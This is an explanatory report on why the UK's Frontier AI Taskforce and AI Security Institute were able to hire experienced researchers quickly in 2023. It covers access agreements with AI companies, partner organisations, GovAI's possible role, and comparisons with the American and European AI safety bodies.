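The promise of access to unreleased models gave researchers a reason to choose the government over a university. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) explains that until then, only the companies could test such models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the government access when they met Sunak in May 2023. Britain was the first country to get this agreement.

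The agreement was vague, and officials spent the following weeks working out what it meant. They asked for the models' weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a neural network and are a company's most valuable secret, but the companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The two sides also agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and that individual testers wouldn't have to identify themselves.

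This took months. In the summer, Hogarth wouldn't tell TIME what access he had secured, if any. On 8 November, Clifford said officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements with the three companies. The researchers whose experience added up to 150 years had therefore joined largely on a promise of access. That promise could still have attracted them, because no other government had one.

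### Partners in place of employees

The Taskforce's 11 partners let it start research before it had a full team. AISI had more than 20 partners by February 2024, including the companies Pattern Labs and Fuzzy Labs. Mian told MPs that officials had not tried to do everything in-house before the summit and were "definitely relying" on expertise elsewhere. Some of the organisations they relied on were quite small.

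Partnerships allowed the Taskforce to produce four demonstrations in time for Bletchley with perhaps 20 researchers. Having good collaborators already in place might have made the job more attractive to candidates, but partnerships don't otherwise explain how the Taskforce hired those researchers. They also had a drawback, because a department learns less about running tests when it contracts them out than when its own staff run them.

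### People who were already trained

All of this depended on suitable people being available to hire. No department can give someone seven years of experience in 18 weeks, so others had trained these people before 2023. GovAI may have done some of that training, as may Cambridge, CLTR and the technical safety groups.

The table sets out what the Taskforce and AISI needed and who is known to have provided it.

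| Need | When | From GovAI | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | From July 2023 | None known | AI companies, technical safety groups, Cambridge and Oxford laboratories |
| Policy staff | Throughout 2023 | At least two secondees to DSIT, not necessarily to the Taskforce | Civil Service; CLTR, one day a week |
| Senior leaders | From September 2023 | Leung, by way of OpenAI | Civil Service, AI companies, universities |
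| Ideas about frontier AI and its testing | Before and during 2023 | Papers, advice and memos | Companies, universities and other research groups |

The early technical hires are the main test of any explanation for the fast hiring, because Hogarth's figures measure them. Three of the five previous workplaces that the Frontier AI Taskforce named in September were AI safety research groups, so the existence of a safety field before 2023 clearly helped. Without it, the Taskforce would have had to hire more people straight from companies or teach general machine-learning researchers about dangerous capabilities. GovAI belonged to the same broad field but trained people for different work.

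Cambridge was involved earlier and more directly than GovAI. Rajkumar, who came from Cambridge, was helping to hire the first researchers by July, and Krueger spent six months helping to set up the Taskforce and AISI.

Leung is the only known GovAI alumna who could have added to the October total. She had spent almost three years at GovAI and about two at OpenAI. If Hogarth counted all five years, she contributed about 5% of the 100 years the team gained between his two reports, and less if he counted only her time at OpenAI. Other alumni may have been among the unnamed staff, but making up even a third of the October total would take about ten people with five years each.

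GovAI may have mattered more for policy staff, who are not included in Hogarth's figures. An official who already understood frontier AI could draft an agreement or brief a minister without months of reading. GovAI's secondees may have done such work at DSIT in 2023, which would have freed others to recruit and prepare for the summit.

Ideas are the contribution that is hardest to measure or date. By the time Hogarth arrived, GovAI's researchers and their co-authors had written about testing models for dangerous capabilities. This work could have helped ministers decide they needed a testing team and helped Hogarth explain the work to recruits. But AI companies and ARC Evals were already running such tests, so the government could have got the idea from them.

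### The American and European bodies

The United States, which announced its own AI Safety Institute just before the Bletchley summit, had several of the same advantages as Britain. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and FedScoop reported that a memo following the order let agencies use a faster process, called direct hire authority, for four types of AI-related job. A second, temporary authority covered supporting work such as bringing new staff on board, but not technical AI posts.

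The United States also had more experts. Most leading AI companies were there, as were Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals. If a supply of trained people were enough to build a testing team, the American institute should have found it easier than Britain did.

The American institute had far less money than the British one. In January 2025, TIME put the British budget at around ten times the American one. That may exaggerate the difference, since Britain's £100 million covered two years. If the American figure was for one year, the British budget was closer to five times as large. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, while AISI's £66 million is worth roughly $88 million.

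Even $10 million would pay 30 researchers at AISI's top rate, just under $6 million in total, but it would leave only about $4 million for managers, computing, outside contracts and everything else. Britain's larger budget probably helped most by giving researchers the resources to do their work.

Britain also got its promises of access earlier. The American institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, about 15 months after Sunak's meeting in Downing Street. By then AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a model before its release. Britain's clearest advantage was timing, which came from decisions Sunak made in the spring and early summer of 2023.

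That lead was mostly in testing. When Mian gave evidence after the summit, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, argued that Britain was behind the United States in giving regulators and public bodies specific instructions on AI. The American government was consulting on requiring every agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. Mian disagreed that Britain was behind, but safety was the only area where he claimed it had moved quickly.

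The EU AI Office is a less useful comparison because its main job is to apply a law, the AI Act. In November 2023 European legislators were still debating whether and how that law should cover the most powerful general-purpose models. Britain could start hiring earlier partly because it had decided not to legislate, so its testers didn't have to wait for Parliament to define their powers, although they also had no power to demand access from a company.

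Europe had fewer experts close at hand. Clifford described Europe's AI companies, such as Mistral in France, as emerging ones that wanted to compete at the frontier, while London already had DeepMind. But GovAI's fellows were available to Washington and Brussels as well as London. By 2024 some had gone to the EU AI Office and others to the US Department of Commerce, which houses the American institute. GovAI's training programmes therefore can't explain why Britain moved first.
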